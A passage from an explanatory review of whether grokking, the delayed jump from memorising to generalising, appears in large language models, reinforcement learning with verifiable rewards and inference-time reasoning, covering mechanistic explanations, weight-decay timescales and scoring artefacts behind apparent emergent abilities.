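# Does grokking carry over to large language models, reasoning training and inference-time computation?

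## What is grokking, and what would count as it in a large language model?

Grokking is a pattern in the training of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A network learns to answer its training examples correctly but keeps failing on new ones. Much later, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it starts answering the new ones correctly too. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the pattern its name after seeing it at OpenAI in a very small transformer, the type of network used in large language models.

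The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. There are 9,312 equations of the form a ÷ b = c (97 choices for a, and 96 for b, since b cannot be zero). The team trained a network with two layers and about 400,000 weights on a random half of them and held out the other half to measure accuracy. Within 1,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, the network answered the training half almost perfectly. It showed very little sign of learning on the held-out half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to match its accuracy on the training half. With the batches of 512 equations the team normally used, 100,000 steps amount to some 11,000 passes through the training half.

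For example, 5 ÷ 3 is 34 in this arithmetic, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 97 + 5. If that equation is in the training half, the network can get it right by memorising it as an isolated fact. But if 10 ÷ 3 is in the held-out half, memorising the first equation doesn't help, and a blind guess has one chance in 97 of being right. A network that has generalised, meaning that it has found the rule, will answer 68. This is twice 34, and it is correct because 3 × 68 = 204, which is 2 × 97 + 10. Finding the rule is harder than it looks, because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input marks 10 as the double of 5, so the network has to learn even that from how the symbols combine across the table.

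The delay depended heavily on how much data the network had. Power and colleagues found long delays when the share of data used for training was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation. With more data, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together. In a related task, composing permutations of five objects, the network trained on around 25 to 30 per cent of the data, and removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. For one polynomial, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table. The link between long delays and limited data is an early reason to doubt that grokking carries over to large language models, because their training text is plentiful, although many individual facts in it are rare.

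### Four criteria

Researchers have since used the word loosely. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that the definition "is not strict" and that a result looks more like grokking to researchers when the gap is longer, the training score is near-perfect or the jump is more abrupt. Four criteria make the claims about language models comparable: the model solves its training examples first (fit), its held-out score stays low while training continues (lag), that score climbs later (rise), and it climbs because a general solution has replaced a memorised one (cause).

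Fit, lag and rise are properties of the training and test curves, and a linear model with no hidden layers can produce all three. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved this in *To Grok Grokking* for ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression plus a penalty on large weights. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is above a small number ε, and t₂ the first step at which the error on new data drops below a larger number c. Grokking is then a long wait, t₂ − t₁, after which the error on new data eventually falls below ε too. Given enough examples and features, weak enough weight decay (a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step) can make the wait arbitrarily long.

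That is why the cause needs its own criterion. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a classifier whose input contains one faint feature that fully determines the right label, along with hundreds of features of pure noise. In a finite training set, the noise happens to correlate slightly with the labels, so the classifier first uses it to fit the examples and learns the true feature slowly. When the noise features are nearly as numerous as the examples (395 against 400 in one experiment), leftover weights on the noise can prolong the delay by spoiling predictions for new data even as the weight on the true feature approaches its correct value. Two runs with similar late rises may therefore have been delayed for different reasons.

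In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) review eleven candidate explanations and point out that several may operate at different stages of the same run. Establishing cause in a language model requires evidence from inside it, such as a circuit (a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation) taking over from stored answers. Weight decay often shortens the delay, but it is not a reliable sign, because the famous run on division used none and Gning and Dohmatob prove that the delay can occur without it.

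The criteria don't include suddenness because a late rise in held-out accuracy can be gradual. Bertolotti and Cazzola do include it in their description, as most accounts do. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fitted the same S-shaped curve to training and held-out accuracy and measured the delay and the steepness separately. They tested a linear model and a small network that had to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. In both cases, longer delays went with gentler rises. Graphs of grokking can make a gradual rise look sudden because, as Xu and colleagues mention, they commonly have a logarithmic step axis, on which the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps takes up no more room than the stretch from 10 to 100. Held-out accuracy in the division run seems to jump on such a graph, but the climb could fill nine tenths of the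 run on an ordinary axis.

### What "training set" and "held-out" mean for a language model

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, throughout an enormous body of text. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The training set is the whole corpus, and *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) puts the usual number of passes through it at about one. This makes the criteria for grokking hard to apply. When a model trains on a passage for the first time, its loss on that passage already measures how well it predicts unseen text, so there is little room for a gap between training and held-out loss. Li and colleagues note that the loss can level off before the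 model has reached the later data, which is hardly memorising in the sense of the division table.

The held-out examples are also of a different type from the training examples, since developers train on next-token prediction and then test on benchmarks of mathematics, code or general knowledge. Researchers looking for grokking therefore have to build their own split between training and held-out examples. Li and colleagues pair groups of pretraining texts with similar benchmark questions, and compare the loss on the texts with the accuracy on the questions. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, use pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. A pair counts as a training example if its decisive phrase occurs word for word in the text of the training period under study, and as held-out otherwise. Both methods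 only approximate a real split. Muckatira and colleagues note that a model may have met the grammatical rule many times in different wording.

Many developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). The model answers problems whose answers a program can check, and it earns a fixed reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model answers each problem several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward for that problem's answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from an algorithm of this kind, with 48 problems per batch and 16 answers to each. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and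 the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

In RLVR the training set is a set of problems, and the model trains on its own answers, which it generates anew each time. Khatri and colleagues went through a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems several times, after setting aside 1,000 at random as held-out examples. The criteria for grokking apply here almost as they do to the division table. Reward on the training problems would have to approach its maximum while the pass rate on held-out problems stayed low, and that pass rate would have to rise later. What counts as memorising is less clear, because the model has no given solution to copy. With repeated problems, though, it could still learn to reproduce whichever of its own answers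 had earned a reward.

Because a model's answers are random samples, a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of what it can do. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@128 of about 72 per cent. Much of the argument about RLVR concerns the difference between pass@1 and pass@k at large k. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that sceptics found trained models do better when k is 1, but the models they started from do as well or better when k is large. On that reading, training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. A jump in pass@1 would then be weak evidence that the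 model had just acquired a general solution.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), large-scale RLVR encourages longer chains. Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution in their standard setting. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use a result from line three on line thirty. Its weights don't change as it writes. Longer reasoning or more samples, both forms of inference-time computation, may improve the model's score on held-out questions, which it never trained on. But fit and lag don't apply, because no training is taking place. Grokking inside an answer is therefore only an analogy, in which tokens stand in for training steps.

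### Three things that go by the same name

Grokking is most often confused with abrupt learning, in which performance stays flat and then improves quickly on training and held-out examples together. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced abrupt learning in a one-layer transformer that had to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16. They drew 256 new lists at every step, so no example was repeated, and training and test loss were nearly identical. The loss plateaued and then fell steeply. During the plateau the network failed on its training examples too, so it did not fit the training data before it generalised, and there was no lag between the two. Power and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022, when they treated an earlier "grok-like" curve as a matter of difficult optimisation rather than generalisation.

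Not everyone uses the term this strictly. Sun and colleagues apply it to a model trained on programming puzzles that spends about 450 steps with fewer than 1 per cent of its programs passing every test, and then climbs to near-perfect scores. The model was failing on its training problems during those 450 steps, so by the four criteria this is abrupt learning rather than grokking. The result is still of considerable interest, because the starting model had solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

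Researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. Gopalani and Hu describe the term as covering jumps that appear with more parameters, more data or more training steps, so the three are easy to confuse. A graph of ability against model size compares separate models, each at the end of its own training, so it cannot show a lag during training. Some of the jumps may also come only from the choice of score.

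The loosest use of "grokking" refers to a change within a single answer, when a model starts with a wrong approach, writes something like "wait", and switches to a better one. The weights are the same before and after the switch, even though it can look like sudden understanding, and the same model might well fail to switch in its next sample. The criteria can address the separate question of whether the tendency to switch appears late in training.

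### Why it matters

Developers use the loss to guide training, along with tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. If late rises in accuracy were common, a level loss would not mean that learning was over, and a test that found an ability missing halfway through would be weak evidence about the finished model. Li and colleagues claim to see such rises in pretraining, where benchmark accuracy in their data climbs after the loss on matching texts has levelled off. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that knowing when an ability begins to generalise could help developers decide when to change the mix of training text, since the loss does not show which abilities a model has acquired.

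Others doubt that the problem arises much in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that test curves in large-scale training typically follow the training curves closely, and that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Progress in reinforcement learning can also be predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the held-out pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training, extended it to 100,000, and found that the actual run followed it closely. Such a forecast helps with planning a training budget but is less useful for predicting one particular skill, because an average over 1,000 problems can rise smoothly while the model acquires the underlying skills at different times, some of them late.

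## Why do small networks grok, and what do the explanations predict for large ones?

The best-understood case of grokking is a very small network that does addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it arrives at its answers. They trained it on about 3,830 sums, 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible. Each epoch, or full pass through the training data, was a single step. The network soon fitted the training sums, but its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs.

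### How the network adds

The network adds a and b modulo 113 by rotating, like a hand on a clock face with 113 marks. Turning by a marks and then by b marks ends at a + b, and sums past 112 wrap around automatically. The first set of weights converts a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the hand goes round as a runs from 0 to 113. The middle of the network combines the pairs using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sine. The last weights then score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

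With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. In this arithmetic, 100 + 50 is 37, which scores 1, but at frequency 14 the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. This is because 45 is eight marks past 37, and eight marks at that frequency make almost one full turn. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, 37 gets 5 points and 45 gets about 1.4, because two of the frequencies give 45 negative scores.

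Nanda and colleagues tested this interpretation by removing parts of the network. When they deleted everything in its output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding noise. When they removed the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the waves (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 or so from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. This is the type of evidence that the cause criterion requires.

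Once they knew the final circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while accuracy stays flat. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the unfinished circuit would do by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and is computed on the training sums, so it measures how well the network would do from memory.

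The network memorises its training sums until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. During circuit formation, between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary loss curves are nearly flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network gradually shifts from memorised answers to trigonometry on its training sums, and the sum of its squared weights shrinks. In the last phase, cleanup, which runs to about epoch 14,000, the weights shrink sharply, the memorised answers fade, and the loss on held-out sums suddenly drops.

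The network has therefore already built the general circuit when accuracy jumps. Accuracy can stay flat through thousands of steps of steady progress, but these two measures can detect that progress only in hindsight, because computing them requires knowing the finished circuit. Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when the jump will come, and that their analysis took much manual work on one small task.

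In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) tried a measure that doesn't depend on the algorithm. It takes the network's representations of held-out examples just before the output layer, and divides the average squared distance between groups with different answers by the average spread within a group. On multiplication modulo 97, this ratio reached 2.5 times its earlier baseline an average of about 950 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95 per cent. It reached that level first in all eight runs, which differed only in their random seed. This advance notice is useful, but the measure requires held-out questions with known answers, so for a language model someone would have to suspect the skill before testing for it.

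### Why the general circuit wins

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the takeover to differences in efficiency between circuits. They call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A network that already answers its training examples correctly can lower its loss further by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, and weight decay shrinks weights. Training therefore gradually moves weight from inefficient circuits to efficient ones.

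Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network has to store each new example. A general rule needs the same amount of weight however many examples there are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that memorising takes 2 units of weight per example and the rule takes 1,000 units in all. With 300 examples, memorising takes 600 units, less than the rule. With 2,000 examples, it takes 4,000, four times as much as the rule. The two need equal weight at 500 examples, the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both solutions, so the critical size stays at 500. The weight needed for memorising may not grow in a straight line in practice, but the argument only requires that it grow with the number of examples while the rule's weight stays fixed.

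Varma and colleagues measured both. They trained some networks on random labels, which follow no rule, so these networks could only memorise. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric circuit produced over 95 per cent of the output. The weight norm (the overall size of the weights) needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of training examples in the memorising networks, but not in those that used the rule.

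For a network to grok, the general rule must be both more efficient than memorization and slower to learn. The evidence is a toy model with two fixed lookup tables, one right everywhere and one right only on the training data, in which training adjusted only the strength of each table. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the held-out loss fell late. When it was more efficient and equally fast, the held-out loss fell along with the training loss. When it was less efficient, the held-out loss never fell.

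The theory also predicts an effect that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising them again takes smaller weights than the rule does, so the network should lose the rule. They trained networks on the whole table of sums modulo 113, then continued on a small part of it. Below a certain number of examples, held-out accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though the networks had already trained on the whole table. This threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The effect, which they called ungrokking, is strong evidence for the theory because an explanation made up to fit the original curves would be unlikely to predict it.

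Their evidence for a half-way state is weaker. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched, and accuracy might settle at an intermediate level. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended that way, one at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The account doesn't explain why the general circuit forms more slowly. Varma and colleagues say its biggest limitation is that it depends on weight decay, since Power and colleagues' division run grokked without it. They guess that gradient descent has its own, weaker bias toward efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to it.

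### How long the wait should be

Most of these experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. At every step it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. Without gradient updates, a weight would shrink to (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of its original size after t steps, which is close to e^(−ηλt). The natural timescale of the decay is therefore 1/(ηλ) steps, after which a weight would be at about 37 per cent of its original size.

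Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which gives a decay period of 1,000 steps. Settings closer to those of large language models, 0.0003 and 0.1, give a period of about 33,000 steps. The addition network finished its cleanup after about 14 periods. If the same multiple held at the slower settings, which is not guaranteed, cleanup would finish after about 470,000 steps.

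Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula of this type. The delay between memorising and generalising is proportional to (1/ηλ) × ln(V₁/V₂), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and V₁ and V₂ are the sums of squared weights just after the network memorises its examples and after it generalises. Because of the logarithm, the delay depends only weakly on the ratio V₁/V₂. Raising the ratio from 7.5 to 28.5, the range in their experiments, lengthens the delay by about two thirds, while cutting weight decay tenfold lengthens it tenfold. Over 293 runs on small tasks, the delay scaled inversely with both weight decay and learning rate, and forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35 per cent on average. The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near its solution, so the formula is better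 supported as an empirical regularity than as a theorem about transformers.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) gives a more general proof. It covers gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, as the weight decay λ shrinks towards zero. Training then splits into two phases. In the fast phase, the weights move as if there were no decay until they reach a set of solutions that all fit the data. In the slow phase, which begins after a time of order 1/λ, they drift along that set towards solutions with smaller weights. Flow time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, so a flow time of 1/λ equals 1/(ηλ) steps. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a similar result and derives a formula for how the first layer of a two-layer network moves in the slow phase.

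A model with two weights shows how weight decay can cause grokking. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example. Starting from (3, 0), training moves the weights to the nearest such pair, (2.5, −0.5), where the training error is zero. Weight decay then slowly moves them along the line of fitting pairs toward the one with the smallest sum of squares, (1, 1), while the training error stays practically zero. If the true rule is x₁ + x₂, the error on the new input (1, 0) falls from 1.5 to 0 during this second stage, long after the model has fit the training example.

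If the true weights were (2.5, −0.5), the same slide would make predictions worse. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem concerns the weights and does not by itself imply any improvement on new data. That depends on whether the solution with small weights is also the general one, which is the question the efficiency argument addresses. The theorem also excludes classification tasks in which the network can get every example right, because the weights would grow without limit unless something constrained them. Modular arithmetic is such a task, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.

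Researchers disputed whether the shrinking weights control the delay before generalisation until they tried holding the weight norm fixed. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a small network on addition modulo 59 and noted the weight norm at which it normally generalised. They then repeated the training, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen level. The network generalised after a median of 1,492 steps at 85 per cent of the usual norm, 4,077 at 100 per cent, 13,426 at 115 per cent and 27,925 at 130 per cent. Grokking therefore doesn't require a particular norm, but the network takes much longer to generalise at a high one. None of the runs at 130 per cent had generalised by step 20,000, and the group admits that it had earlier mistaken this delay for proof that large weights prevent grokking.

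The result is much weaker in networks with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size. When Truong and colleagues added it to a one-layer transformer, holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed grokking by a factor of two at most. Shrinking most of the weights hardly changes what such a network computes, because the normalisation undoes it. Large language models also contain normalisation layers, so it is doubtful that the weight norm predicts grokking in them, even if it governs grokking in the smallest networks. The norm also gave little warning of grokking in Golwala's eight runs on multiplication. It had fallen by a quarter, the threshold, only about 450 steps after the jump in accuracy, though it may have started falling early, as it did in the addition network.

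### Explanations that don't begin with weight decay

Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks, unlike the one in the division run, grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes networks whose weight norm starts to grow when grokking begins, whereas the cleanup phase would suggest that it shrinks.

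One family of explanations concerns how a network uses its features, the internal quantities it computes from the input. In the "lazy" regime, the weights barely move from their starting values, and the network fits its examples by recombining the features it began with. In the "rich" regime, it learns new features. On this view, grokking is a late switch from lazy to rich. According to Boursier and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that such a switch can occur with large initial weights and a little weight decay, and found that it happens later and less sharply without weight decay, while Kumar and colleagues (2024) put more stress on grokking with no weight decay. The two positions are close for classification, because ordinary gradient descent already has a slow bias towards simpler solutions and weight decay speeds it up. In regression, where the network predicts a number,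 Boursier and colleagues know of no case of grokking without weight decay.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to large initial weights. As Miller, O'Neill and Bui summarise the idea in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), solutions that generalise lie in a shell of moderate weight norm, or overall weight size. A network that starts with large weights fits its data outside the shell, and regularisation then slowly moves it inwards. By choosing small datasets and large initial weights, the Omnigrok team produced grokking outside arithmetic, in image classification and sentiment analysis. The explanation says little about grokking without regularisation, and Truong and colleagues cite work by Golechha that found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. *Omnigrok* still makes the useful point that, on realistic tasks,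 researchers often had to create the delay deliberately.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neural network. A linear model has no features to learn, so the switch from lazy to rich learning cannot explain every case of grokking. In both cases, grokking disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity. They also lengthened the delay in small neural networks by padding the inputs with random digits that the networks had to learn to ignore.

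Another explanation is rounding error. A classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Once a network has memorised its examples, it can keep reducing the loss just by scaling up its scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of 17 points over a single rival makes the computer round the right answer's probability to exactly 1. The computed loss on that example is then zero, and the network has practically nothing more to learn from it. Prieto and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports that they showed it prevents grokking in runs without regularisation, and that a numerically stable replacement for softmax fixes the problem. Weight decay may help partly by keeping the scores small. This would explain why many runs without decay get stuck, but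 not why the other runs settle on the general solution.

### Model size against data

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) compares how long a model takes to memorise with how long it takes to generalise. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo various primes, using half of each table. The memorisation time is the number of epochs a model needs to fit random labels that hold as much information as the training half. The generalisation time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the held-out half. A model should grok only if it memorises faster than it generalises.

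Let p be the prime and P the number of weights. On ten primes from 97 to 139, the best-fitting laws were:

- generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)
- memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

Here f is the fraction of the model's storage that the training labels would fill. Song and Ye estimate the storage at 0.785 bits per weight, and the labels for p = 113 take up about 43,000 bits. By these laws, a model with 200,000 weights takes about 210 epochs to memorise the labels and 120 to learn the rule, so it generalises without delay, even though it has more than enough storage to memorise them all. A model with a million weights takes about 7 epochs to memorise the labels and 21 to learn the rule, so it groks.

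The curves cross twice, at roughly 240,000 and 5 million weights when p = 113. Above the upper crossing, the model again finds the rule faster than it memorises. A larger prime makes the table larger, which slows memorisation and brings the crossings closer together. They meet at p of about 168 (95 per cent interval 149 to 193), and above that no model of any size should grok consistently.

The observations agree only roughly with the predictions. Song and Ye counted a model size as grokking if all ten of its runs showed a delay. They found no such size at 193, 197 or 199, but found five beyond the predicted limit at 173, 181 and 191. Grokking also began in models about a third smaller than the crossing point implied. The constants must be refitted for each training set-up, so the formulas can't safely be extrapolated to models with billions of weights. The useful findings are that the delay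 disappears when the data are plentiful relative to the model, and that a model with the capacity to memorise does not necessarily do so first.

### The part played by chance

All of these laws describe averages, and single runs can depart from them for trivial reasons. Ootani trained a language-model-style transformer with only 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10, and counted how many random seeds led to at least 70 per cent held-out accuracy. Changing only the number of processor threads switched 49 of 300 seeds between success and failure, because it changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. The total number of successes changed little, from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor switched 19 of 100 seeds, with totals of 86 and 85.

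If Ootani had looked at only one seed, he could have reported that threads or graphics processors control grokking, and he says that his early runs did suggest both. The strength of weight decay, by contrast, did affect the success rate, which was 20 per cent with no decay, 90 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues grokked reliably at 1.0. Ootani's runs are weak examples of grokking by the four criteria, because held-out accuracy trailed training accuracy only briefly. The risk of relying on a single run still matters for large models, which developers can rarely afford to train several times. Nobody knows whether rounding matters as much at that scale.

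### Predictions for large models

Small networks grok only when the number of training examples falls within a middle range. With too few examples, memorising them is more efficient than learning the rule, so the network keeps memorising. With very many, the network learns the rule before it has finished memorising. In between, grokking also requires something that favours the general solution, usually weight decay, and enough training steps for it to take effect.

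A large language model could fall within this band when it makes many passes over a fixed set of facts or problems. The relevant dataset size is the number of distinct examples of the particular skill, which may be small even in an enormous corpus. Training for enough steps may be the harder condition to meet. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps, and if the learning rate falls tenfold during training, as it does in many schedules, the timescale grows to 330,000. The far smaller learning rates common in reinforcement learning lengthen it further.

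Where a model sees each text only once, the delay should nearly vanish. Storing a passage doesn't help to predict the next one unless something in it recurs, so a memorising circuit uses parameters and brings almost no benefit. The loss on text from earlier in training should then stay close to the loss on unseen text. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and held-out loss disappeared in small networks given enough training sums. A wide gap that closed late in single-pass training would be evidence against this account, or a sign that the corpus contained more repetition than its developers thought.

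Sudden improvements could still occur without a gap. In those same data-rich runs, both losses fell sharply after some number of epochs. Varma and colleagues expect a language model's overall improvement to be smoother, because the model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these will form at different speeds. Their explanation of a sharp late jump requires one fast memorising solution, one slow general solution and nothing in between. A single narrow skill in a language model might meet that condition, but the model as a whole almost certainly doesn't.

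The efficiency argument also makes a prediction that researchers could test without waiting for a late rise in test accuracy. If a language model has learned a rule and then trains for a long time with weight decay on only a few examples of it, the model should lose the rule but keep the examples memorized. This should happen only below a certain number of examples, and that number should not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Ordinary forgetting, in which new material overwrites old, gives no reason to expect either the threshold or its independence from weight decay.

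## What else can make a performance curve jump?

A language model's test score can jump because of how researchers score its answers, because the developers changed something during the training run, or because the model has only just learned the task, on both its training examples and new ones. All of these can look like grokking on a graph of test score against training steps.

### Scores that require every step to be right

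Suppose a task takes 20 steps and only a fully correct answer earns a point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. Per-step accuracies of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 then give success rates of about 1, 12, 36 and 82 per cent, while the expected number of wrong steps falls from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.2. The largest drop in errors, from 4 to 2, raises the success rate only from about 1 to 12 per cent.

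Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many emergent abilities come from the choice of score. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), so an answer of L tokens is fully correct with probability e^(−L × loss). This probability changes smoothly, but for a long answer it stays near zero and then climbs steeply as models grow.

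They tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

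They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A short test usually misses rare successes. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will score zero on about nine out of ten 100-question tests.

Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives a point when the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models.

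Steps in a real task aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets every step right in 80 per cent of its attempts and every step wrong in the rest also has a per-step accuracy of 0.80, but its success rate is 80 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Researchers can't calculate one score from the other, so they have to measure both. The formula also can't explain grokking in modular arithmetic, where the answer is a single token and the held-out loss, a continuous measure, drops late too.

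### Thresholds that remain under a continuous score

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, still show jumps when a different metric is used. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the overall gain by the median gain between neighbouring model sizes. For four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the result is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

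*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. Those four were MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each; its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval; and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese.

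On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues still found a threshold when they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but they argue that this need not mean progress on the task. A model that picks one of four options at random with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75 because it is better calibrated, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer.

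This is good evidence that some thresholds aren't just a product of scoring, at least for the two exams. Du and colleagues didn't repeat the check on the mathematics problems, where the p-to-the-power-L effect should be strongest because a solution takes several steps. They compare their thresholds with grokking and suggest that a model may fit some patterns, such as addition, while it still underfits the whole corpus. But their curves plot test scores against average loss on the corpus, which doesn't show whether a model had already fitted the relevant training text when its scores began to rise.

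The question format can still affect the curve when the score is continuous. To do well on MMLU, a model needs to know the answer and to express it by choosing a letter. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to retrieve facts in six formats. It could complete a sentence or fill in a blank by step 70,000, answer an open question by step 85,000 and handle multiple choice by step 99,000. It couldn't handle multiple-choice questions with a negation until step 868,000, and it learned to judge whether a statement was true only in a later training stage on long documents. A researcher who tested only true-or-false judgments would conclude that the model learned the facts much later than it did.

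The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains when the score, the subset of questions or the prompt is changed, and then looking for a mechanism inside the model. A jump that disappears when the prompt changes may still be real learning, but the model has learned to handle only one type of question.

### Runs that either succeed or fail

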